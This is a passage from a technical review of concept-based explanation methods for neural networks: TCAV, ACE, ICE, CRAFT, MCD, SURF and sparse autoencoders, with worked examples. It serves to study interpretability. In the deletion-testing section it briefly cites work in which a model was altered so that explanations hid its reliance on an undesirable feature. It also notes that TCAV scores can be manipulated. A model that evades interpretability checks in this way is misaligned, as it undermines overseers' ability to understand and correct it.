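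Correlations in the test data can even make a network appear to have learned something it never encountered. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise skin cancers and tested it on pictures with an added image of a microscope lens. The network had never seen this mark in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. Yet the more often the mark appeared with melanoma in the test pictures, the greater its importance as measured by a linear probe, up to 12% of the total for 18 concepts and diagnoses. The probe can predict the mark from the network's representation of melanoma when the two coincide.

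Rane and colleagues propose analysing all the concepts together. Their method estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. By this estimate, the mark explained less than 1% of the variance in each of the last two layers. The method also estimates how much variance the concepts leave unexplained, which can reveal that the list of concepts is incomplete. But a concept can explain little variance and still be important, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiment showed.

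A simpler check is to test each probe on the other concepts as well as its own. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this for two small language models. Probes on the models' middle layers were nearly perfect on their own concepts and no better than chance on the others, so concepts need not overlap. However, the network itself may combine two concepts if they always occurred together in its training data. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on shapes that were red if and only if they were triangles, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were almost identical.

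### Which concepts, and how many

The choice of labelled pictures can change an explanation even when the concepts have the same names. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a scene-recognition network using two picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They built concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts from each collection. The concepts were fairly easy to detect in both, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1. For "rock" it was slightly negative.

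Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained each scene as a weighted sum of the concepts that predicted the network's answer. For a hockey arena, the main concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. One likely cause is that the two collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and "dog" was among the main concepts for cornfields only with Pascal. They recommend using pictures similar to the network's training pictures. Splitting one collection in half and comparing the two resulting CAVs would also help, since some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

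A second problem is that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median detection score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The explanation for "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably does not recognise bathrooms mainly by finding a bathtub first. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easy to learn. This may be too strict, because several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer, but an explanation that gives a large weight to a hard concept deserves suspicion.

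Finally, people can use only a limited number of concepts at once. Some methods draw on more than 1,000, so Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in a picture and then predict which of four scenes the network would choose. With a list of 8 concepts, participants recognised 72% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per picture. With 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. Their predictions were no more accurate with the longer list, at 65% with 8 concepts and 64% with 32. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. A group that saw example pictures instead of concepts reached 60% accuracy in 12 seconds. Results varied so much between participants that this small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that concepts help more than examples.

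## Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept

An accurate probe for "striped" shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, one that is high for horse-shaped bodies and one that is high for stripes. If the zebra score is three times the body number, a probe can detect stripes perfectly even though the zebra score doesn't depend on them. This can easily happen because the network computes every class score from the same layer. The network may use stripes to recognise tigers but not zebras, so a test of whether it uses a concept has to specify a class.

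Kim and colleagues introduced such a test, TCAV ("testing with CAVs"), along with CAVs. The evaluator takes pictures of a class, checks whether a small step along the CAV would raise each picture's class score, and counts the pictures for which it would.

### From a gradient to a TCAV score

As before, h(x) is the activation vector of photograph x, and gₖ turns it into the score for class k. The gradient ∇gₖ lists how fast the score rises as each entry of the activation vector increases. Moving a small distance ε along the CAV v therefore changes the score by about ε times the inner product of the gradient and v. Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero gives the sensitivity score:

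S(x) = lim [gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v.

In the two-number layer, the gradient of the zebra score is (3, 0) and the CAV for stripes is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is 0. The TCAV score combines the sensitivities for a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures of class k).

A score near 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score around 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. The layer being tested must have a non-linear step after it. Nicolson and colleagues point out that without one, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

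Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, and any CAV produces a TCAV score, so the evaluator has to check that the score differs from what a meaningless direction would give:

1. Train the CAV many times, with the same concept pictures but a new random comparison set each time, and compute a TCAV score for each.
2. Train random CAVs, which separate one set of random pictures from another, and compute their TCAV scores too.
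3. Compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where m, s and n are each group's mean, standard deviation and size.

If 30 CAVs for "striped" score 0.70 on average with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 30 random CAVs score 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then t is 3.8, which easily passes the p < 0.01 threshold that Nicolson and colleagues use. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs and compared their mean score with 0.5 instead of with random CAVs. Their test rejected a high score that "dotted" received for zebras in one layer.

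The test is easy to pass. With 500 scores and a standard deviation of 0.15, even an average of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5. All the runs also use the same concept pictures, so the test does not show that another set of striped pictures would give the same result.

### Captions with a known reliability

To check whether TCAV gives the right answer, Kim and colleagues applied it to their four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each network was trained with a different share of wrong captions. A network can use the caption to classify a picture if the captions are always right, but has to use the object if they are often wrong.

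Kim and colleagues trained one CAV on pictures of the class and another on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. They compared the TCAV scores with whether each network relied mainly on the picture or the caption, which they judged by its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, however reliable the captions were, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose too.

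This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different concepts when a network relies much more on one than the other. The comparison covers only four networks, and the right answer is approximate, since a network might do badly on pictures without captions partly because they look unfamiliar. Most practical questions are also harder, because concepts such as "striped" and "zigzagged" resemble each other much more than a cucumber resembles a printed word.

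Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted to make it rely less on that sign. The explanation was consistent with the error, but nobody tested whether reducing the network's reliance on the sign would correct it.

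### How a small change in the CAV moves the score

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a picture with a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as much as one with a sensitivity of 10. Suppose a class has five pictures, and two runs with different random comparison sets give CAVs about 13 degrees apart:

| Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.4, 0.917) |
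|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.10 | −0.26 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the last sensitivity changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. The average sensitivity is 0.31 in both cases.

Using more comparison pictures reduces the variance of a CAV roughly as 1/N, where N is their number, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline pictures, whose true sensitivity is close to zero. If the CAV in the example settles at (0.447, 0.894) as N grows, it is perpendicular to the last gradient, so the true sensitivity of the last picture is exactly zero. Any estimate of the CAV will miss slightly to one side or the other, so the sign of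 that picture's estimated sensitivity remains random and the score keeps switching between 0.6 and 0.8. Adding more pictures of the class may not help either, because they all share the same CAV and the borderline ones can change sign together.

If the true sensitivity is small but not zero, an evaluator can determine its sign with enough data, but this may take many examples. If the estimate from N examples has a standard error of σ/√N and the true sensitivity is 2% of σ, the evaluator needs about 6,800 examples to get the sign right 95% of the time.

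Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the comparison pictures among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. However, each run has fewer pictures and so a noisier CAV, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If a CAV trained on all the pictures would get the sign of some sensitivity right 84% of the time, dividing them equally among five runs would lower that to 67% for each CAV.

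### Replacing yes-or-no votes with graded ones

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose training one CAV on all the available pictures and giving each picture a graded value, Φ(αS). Here S is the picture's sensitivity to the concept, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A strongly negative sensitivity counts as almost 0, a strongly positive one as almost 1, and one near zero as about 0.5. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. At very high α the method gives the ordinary TCAV score, and at very low α every picture counts as 0.5.

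They derive two useful settings for α. Both depend on τ, the standard deviation of a picture's sensitivity across repeated samples of the data used to train the CAV:

- With α = 1/τ, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior reason to expect either sign.
- With α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), the score has the same average as the mean of s separate runs and no more variance, provided that the errors follow a normal distribution and τ is known.

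Suppose random sampling shifts both entries of the CAV in the example by about 0.1, independently. With the probability setting, the last picture's vote is 0.96 for the first CAV and 0.30 for the second. The class scores are 0.79 and 0.66, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13. With the setting that matches five runs, the class scores are 0.76 and 0.67, and the gap shrinks to 0.09.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 examples per CAV, drawing each sample 250 times. The ordinary TCAV score varied most from sample to sample, and the score from the setting that matches several runs varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so graded votes mainly affect how certain a score looks.

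They also compared the votes with the signs given by a CAV trained on a larger reference set, which they built in two ways. One pooled all species. If most of the yellow-breasted birds in a collection are warblers, a CAV that compares all birds with and without yellow breasts will partly represent warblers. The other reduced this problem by comparing birds within each species and averaging the differences. The probability setting agreed best with the pooled reference, while the more cautious setting agreed better with the balanced one. Measured against the balanced reference, the error of some graded scores rose slightly with more data, because the CAVs were converging on a somewhat different direction. Graded votes account for uncertainty in estimating the CAV but don't test whether it represents the right concept.

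If an evaluator can estimate τ well, one CAV with graded votes seems the better choice because it uses all the data at once. Averaging several runs is simpler and requires no assumption about the errors.

### Scores that differ between layers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and different layers can give opposite results. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In their melanoma network, a ruler in the picture seemed to raise the melanoma score when they tested one layer and lower it when they tested another.

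Part of the reason is that most networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an entry of 2 then raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −3 has no effect. So no single vector in the later layer can reproduce a step along the earlier CAV for every picture. To measure the mismatch, Nicolson and colleagues take a small step along the CAV in the earlier layer, pass the result forward, and compare it with a step along the later layer's CAV:

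consistency error = ‖f(a + v₁) − (f(a) + v₂)‖,

where a is the earlier activation vector, f is the part of the network between the two layers, and v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs. Random directions show how large the error could be, and a vector optimised to minimise it shows how small.

They also propose a simpler check on the TCAV scores. If p is the share of layers in which the concept scores higher than random CAVs do, the agreement between layers is |2p − 1|. This is 1 if all layers give the same result and 0 if they split evenly. For 96 pairs of concepts and classes in a standard image network, agreement averaged 0.87, but about 14% of the pairs scored 0.5 or less, which corresponds to at least two of eight layers differing from the rest. An evaluator who tests a single layer would usually get the majority result, but would not know when that layer was an exception.

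*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) builds one global CAV per concept to try to remove the disagreement between layers. The method compresses the CAVs from all layers to a common size, trains a small network to bring those for the same concept closer together, merges them, and translates the result back into each layer. In GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the zebra class's TCAV scores across layers fell from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped" and from 0.218 to 0.019 for "dotted".

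However, their training procedure directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so some of this improvement is guaranteed. If two layers really respond differently to stripes, a global CAV will hide the difference. The steadier scores were also not always more informative, as in another network where "striped" and "zigzagged" both averaged 0.597 for zebras. It therefore seems safer to report each layer's score separately and treat disagreement between layers as a finding.

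People can also deliberately manipulate TCAV scores, so an evaluator should not rely on scores supplied by someone with a stake in the result.

### Entangled concepts

A CAV for one concept may partly represent another, and TCAV can greatly exaggerate the overlap. Suppose the CAV for "red" has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the direction for "triangle", and the class score depends only on "triangle". A step towards "red" is also a tiny step towards "triangle", so the sensitivity is slightly positive for every picture and the TCAV score for "red" is 1. The significance test will not detect this error if the overlap is the same in every run.

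Nicolson and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a network on shapes in which only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be other colours. "Red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", but not when colours and shapes were independent. They think the network probably did not use colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But every red striped shape in these data is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Red striped squares, which were not in the training data, would better test whether the network uses colour.

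To detect entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between the CAVs of all the concepts and checking whether the values are as expected. "Field" should be close to "grass", for example, but a high similarity between "red" and "triangle" could indicate entanglement. Negative similarities matter too. In the network trained on independent colours and shapes, the CAV for "red" had a negative similarity to those for "blue" and "green", so a high score for "red" might partly mean that the absence of blue raises the class score.

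### Concepts tied to a position

In a convolutional network, a layer's activation vector is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. A CAV has the same layout, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues plot the norm of the CAV's numbers at each position as a heat map. A roughly even map suggests that position doesn't matter, while a bright area shows where the CAV most influences the sensitivity score. They average the maps over many runs because individual CAVs often have uneven patterns that cancel out in the average.

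In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the probe more accurate but reduced this imbalance only slightly, so the network itself may represent dark borders differently at the top and bottom.

Testing a concept's position can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and built separate CAVs for stripes on each side. For that class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random CAVs. An evaluator could use the same method to test whether a medical network responds to a sign only when it appears in a particular part of the scan.

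### Gradients and interventions

A gradient provides causal information, but only about an extremely small change to the activation vector. Removing a concept can have a very different effect. Suppose the zebra score rises with the amount of stripes until it reaches a maximum. For a zebra with more than enough stripes to reach it, the score's sensitivity to stripes is zero, but removing all the stripes might reduce the score to zero.

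The direction of the step can also be wrong. In the earlier example with varying lighting, stripes add (1, 0) to an activation vector, but a trained classifier gives the CAV (1, −1). A class score with gradient (0, −1) then has a positive sensitivity for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1, even though adding stripes would not change the class score.

An intervention changes the activation vector by a realistic amount and runs the rest of the network. To remove "striped", an evaluator can replace a with

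a′ = a − (a · v − m)v,

where v is a CAV of length 1 and m is the average of a · v for plain pictures. The evaluator then records how far the zebra score falls and compares this with the effect of equally large steps in random directions. A large step can produce an activation vector unlike that of any real photograph, which is why Nicolson and colleagues usually limited theirs to 1% of the average vector's length. And if the CAV is entangled with another concept, the intervention will remove part of that concept too.

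Editing the photograph avoids relying on the CAV, though it may change more than the stripes. If painting out the stripes lowers the zebra score, and moving the activation vector back along the CAV lowers it by a similar amount, the CAV probably captures most of the stripe information the network uses. If only the edited photograph lowers the score, the network may still depend on stripes in a way the CAV does not represent.

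## Discovering concepts without labels and checking that they explain the output

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. An evaluator would probably test whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes, but might never think to test whether it recognises basketballs by the players' jerseys. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used an algorithm to find the concepts, and it ranked jerseys as more important to the "basketball" label than the ball itself. Of the 50 training pictures of basketballs they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

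Methods that discover concepts without labels find parts of images that the network represents similarly, and a person then names them. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the right concepts in advance, but has to check afterwards whether the discovered concepts explain the network's output.

### From picture patches to named concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE, explains one class at a time:

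1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each into segments at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with a plain colour, and record its activation vector.
3. Group similar activation vectors by k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest of several centres, and discard the outliers.
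4. Treat each cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.
5. Show a person some segments from the highest-scoring clusters and ask for a name.

When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe such clusters in one word, just over half gave the most common word or a synonym, so the names are reasonable but not certain.

ACE has two weaknesses that later methods try to fix. A resized segment on a plain background looks unlike the network's training pictures, and each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a zebra's legs and the grass around them. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which uses no segments and instead splits the activation vector at each position in the network's last grid into several concepts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues,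 2022) does the same with rectangular crops, which many networks are also trained on. If a concept is hard to name, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and splits them again using an earlier layer.

### A worked factorisation

ICE and CRAFT both use non-negative matrix factorisation. The evaluator puts the activation vectors of n patches into the rows of a table A, chooses a number of concepts r, and looks for two smaller tables U and W:

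minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a patch. Because no entry in either matrix is negative, each patch is represented as a sum of concepts, with none subtracted.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the method finds the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A person looks at the patches with the largest amounts of each and names them "stripes" and "grass":

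| Patch | Activation vector | Amount of stripes | Amount of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | (4, 0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Lawn | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Legs in tall grass | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 |

For a new photograph, the evaluator keeps the same directions and finds the non-negative amounts of each that best fit the photograph's activation vector. If that vector is (2, 1, 6), the best fit is 3 of stripes and 2 of grass. These amounts give (3, 2, 5), leaving a remainder of (−1, −1, 1) that the explanation omits.

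In the last layer of many networks, a class score is a weighted sum of the units, so ICE can calculate each concept's importance from the weights. If the zebra score has weights (1, −1, 2), the photograph scores 2 − 1 + 12 = 13. One unit of stripes adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the score and one unit of grass adds −1 + 2 = 1. The photograph has 3 units of stripes and 2 of grass, so the explanation attributes 9 points to stripes and 2 to grass. The other 2 points come from the remainder.

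CRAFT instead shrinks the concepts by random amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept causes, alone or in combination with others. This share is called the total Sobol index. Fel and colleagues prefer this index to TCAV scores because gradients become noisier further from the output. In one of their examples, a network classified an image of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

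The same activations can have several equally good factorisations. Rocchi and colleagues raised this problem for concept discovery in general. Fel and colleagues found that their results varied little between runs, but no theorem guarantees this.

### How much of the output the concepts cover

A list of important concepts can still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore define the completeness of a set of concepts as

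completeness = (a_c − a_r) / (a_m − a_r),

where a_c is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the concept amounts, using the rest of the network, a_m is the network's own accuracy and a_r is the accuracy of guessing. They give the example of a model that reports whether an odd number of coins landed heads. Someone who knows every coin but one can only guess, so the completeness is 0. Adding the last coin raises it to 1. Their method, ConceptSHAP, searches for a complete set and then divides the credit by averaging how much each concept adds to every possible subset of the others.

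Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, compute a different kind of completeness from the weights of the last layer. In MCD, a concept can be a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction, so a few concepts can cover more of the latent space. If w is the list of weights for a class and w⊥ is the part of it perpendicular to all the concepts, then

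completeness = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖².

For the zebra weights, ‖w‖² is 6 and ‖w⊥‖² is 4/3, so stripes and grass have a completeness of 0.78. MCD also counts the remainder as an extra concept, so the contributions add up exactly (9 + 2 + 2 = 13). But nobody can name the remainder, so an exact sum does not mean a person has a full explanation. In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues chose enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, which left half of ‖w‖² outside the named concepts.

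Kůr and colleagues prove that if the output changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the latent space, the typical error in the output is at most L times the typical error in the rebuilt activation vectors. In the example, L is √6 and the remainder has length √3, so the bound is about 4.2, while the actual error is 2. Accurate rebuilding therefore guarantees an accurate output, but a large remainder may be harmless if it is orthogonal to the class weights. They also point out that the contributions explain the output computed from the rebuilt vector, which is 11 in the example, rather than the original output of 13.

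### Testing an explanation by deleting concepts

One way to check an explanation is to remove the concepts it ranks highest and see whether the network then misclassifies the pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had got right. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 classes, including zebras, the network still chose the right label over 80% of the time, so it apparently relies on the zebra's skin more than its shape.

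These results are hard to interpret because it isn't clear what should replace a deleted concept. A grey patch isn't neutral, and its outline may reveal what was there. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues warn in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that an algorithm that fills the gap from its surroundings may restore the missing object. Setting a concept's amount to zero in the latent space may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts.

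Deletion can also produce inputs unlike any the network saw in training, such as a zebra with a grey hole in its side. Training didn't teach the network how to respond to such a picture, so accuracy may fall even if the network doesn't rely on the deleted stripes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, cite earlier work in which researchers changed how a model behaved on such unnatural inputs so that the explanation didn't reveal the model's reliance on an undesirable feature.

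A deletion test can favor a poor explanation even when the deletions are realistic. Vielhaben and colleagues note that accuracy would fall fastest if a method treated the whole animal as one concept, which would be no more informative than a heat map. When they tested two methods that force concepts to be perpendicular, accuracy fell after the first deletion and then stopped falling.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether for the first two reasons. This seems too strict. Ghorbani and colleagues also deleted concepts in random order, which partly controls for how strange the altered pictures are. The objection about unfamiliar inputs is also weaker in the last layer, where the class scores are weighted sums, so a given change in the activations has the same effect on the scores for any input. But the evaluator still has to decide how to represent the absence of a concept.

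### Predicting the output with a surrogate

Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the picture unchanged and use a function, called a surrogate, to estimate the network's output from the explanation. The evaluator then compares this estimate with the real output.

The surrogate stands for the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the output, so it should be simple. Zhang and colleagues rebuild the whole activation vector and run the network's own classifier on it. Yeh and colleagues train a two-layer network to do the rebuilding. A person who reads "stripes, very important; grass, less important" can't do either in their head. If a complex surrogate recovers the right answer, that may be because of the surrogate's own computation rather than the explanation. Both surrogates also ignore the importance scores, so they would give the same result if those scores were wrong.

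Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF, uses only what the explanation provides. To predict the score of class i, it multiplies the amount of each concept, cᵢₖ, by its stated importance for that class, αᵢₖ, and adds up the results:

predicted score of class i = Σ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ.

SURF learns nothing from data. It reports the average absolute error in the class scores and, after converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax, a probability error:

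probability error = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, averaged over pictures,

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's. The result lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes.

To find out which measures work, Kumar and Ahuja needed explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They took ResNet50, trained it further to recognise 101 kinds of object, and made three explanations. The first used the network's own final weights as concept directions and importances, so it was exactly right. The second kept the directions but had random importances. The third was entirely random. A sound measure should give the first an error of zero and the other two increasingly large errors. The table shows the probability error each surrogate produced, averaged over ten runs:

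| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, with its original training method | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passed the test. ICE's surrogate rated the explanation with random importances as perfect, and ConceptSHAP's rated it as much better than the exact one. ConceptSHAP's surrogate has about a million trainable weights, so its score depends heavily on how its training turns out.

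### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues' version of MCD, uses a segmentation model to find more recognisable regions. CDISCO finds directions with a singular value decomposition. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

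| Method | Same top class as the network | Probability error | Error in class scores | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |

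ICE reproduced the network's top class 98.9% of the time, but its probability error was 0.628. For example, suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 95%, and the surrogate gives it 32% and spreads the rest thinly over the other 100 classes. Both choose the same class, but the probability error is 0.63, and the explanation makes the network look very uncertain when it was almost certain. In the randomisation test, SURF's surrogate still chose the network's top class 97.5% of the time with random importances, so agreement on the top class is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

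Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to how most of these methods find concepts. ICE, for example, learns each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. To predict the "horse" score of a zebra photograph, the surrogate has to describe the zebra using horse concepts, which may fit badly. An ICE explanation may therefore be a fair guide to why "zebra" scored high but a poor guide to how close "horse" came. That matters, for example, to a doctor who wants to know whether the network nearly gave a different diagnosis.

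The SAE had the lowest probability error, 0.195, but still put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It learned 505 directions from pictures of all classes together and used five at a time, so it avoided describing one class with another's concepts. Its error was 0.226 on InceptionV3 but 0.567 on VGG11, an older network, where it matched the top class only 62.4% of the time. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, the SAE surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own error was 5.14 years. On a task with yes-or-no questions about faces, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the answers and the SAE 81.9%.

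In the earlier test, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the entirely random explanation. CRAFT's error may be partly due to the units of its importance scores, which are Sobol indices. A Sobol index is a share of variance, so it can rank concepts correctly, but multiplying it by a concept's amount doesn't give a class score, and it doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers that score. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute CRAFT's rankings, but a person can't work out the output from the importance scores alone.

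Five concepts per class is fewer than some of these methods normally use, so Kumar and Ahuja repeated the object test with more. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. Adding concepts would evidently not help most of these methods much, and the longer list would be harder to read.

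The benchmark covers only the final layer, where the class scores are weighted sums. In earlier layers the relation is non-linear, so a correct explanation could get a bad SURF score. SURF also doesn't test whether people can understand the concepts. The exact explanation in the randomisation test has no error, but it consists of a single direction per class, and saying that the network predicted "zebra" because of its zebra direction doesn't help anyone understand the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a separate test of whether people can interpret the concepts.

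## Checking sparse autoencoder features against random baselines

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) predicted the network's scores best of the seven discovery methods that Kumar and Ahuja compared. SAEs are also a popular way to look for concepts inside language models, where a single SAE can produce tens of thousands of features with plausible descriptions. To find out how strong the evidence from those descriptions is, several groups have prevented an SAE, or the model it analyzes, from learning much and then run the usual tests.

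### More features than dimensions

Researchers call a property that a network represents a feature. "Striped" may be one, but a feature need not match any concept people have. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once. An activation vector x is then

x = Σ aⱼfⱼ,

where the fⱼ are the feature directions and nearly all of the amounts aⱼ are zero.

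For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: stripes at (1, 0), grass at (−0.5, 0.87) and water at (−0.5, −0.87). A photograph with only 2 units of stripes gives the vector (2, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers the right amounts. A photograph with 2 units each of stripes and grass gives (1, 1.73), and the same procedure returns 1, 1 and 0, which identifies the right features but gives only half the amount of each. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

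A wide layer has room for far more directions that hardly interfere with each other. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

The hypothesis became popular because it could explain some puzzling neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a network that produces one number. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several features. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. In the two-dimensional example, both entries of the vector respond to several features, even though each feature has its own clear direction.

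### How an SAE finds and names features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. The decoder then uses z to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one SAE feature, and the matching entry of z is the amount of it. Training adjusts both tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, and the constants b_enc and b_dec, to minimise

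‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|,

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once. With λ = 0.1 and the three directions above, the photograph with only stripes costs 0 + 0.2. The one with stripes and grass costs 1 + 0.2, because the SAE rebuilds only half of its vector.

Newer versions limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains smaller lists of features nested inside the full one.

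Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers use language models to describe and score them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used this procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages of text that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Take 50 other passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.
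4. Give a second language model the description and ask which passages activate the feature.
5. Report the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

A vague description can score well on this test. If a feature responds only to the names of antibiotics, the description "medical text" will get a nearly perfect score, since random passages are rarely about medicine.

### A test with 3,200 known features

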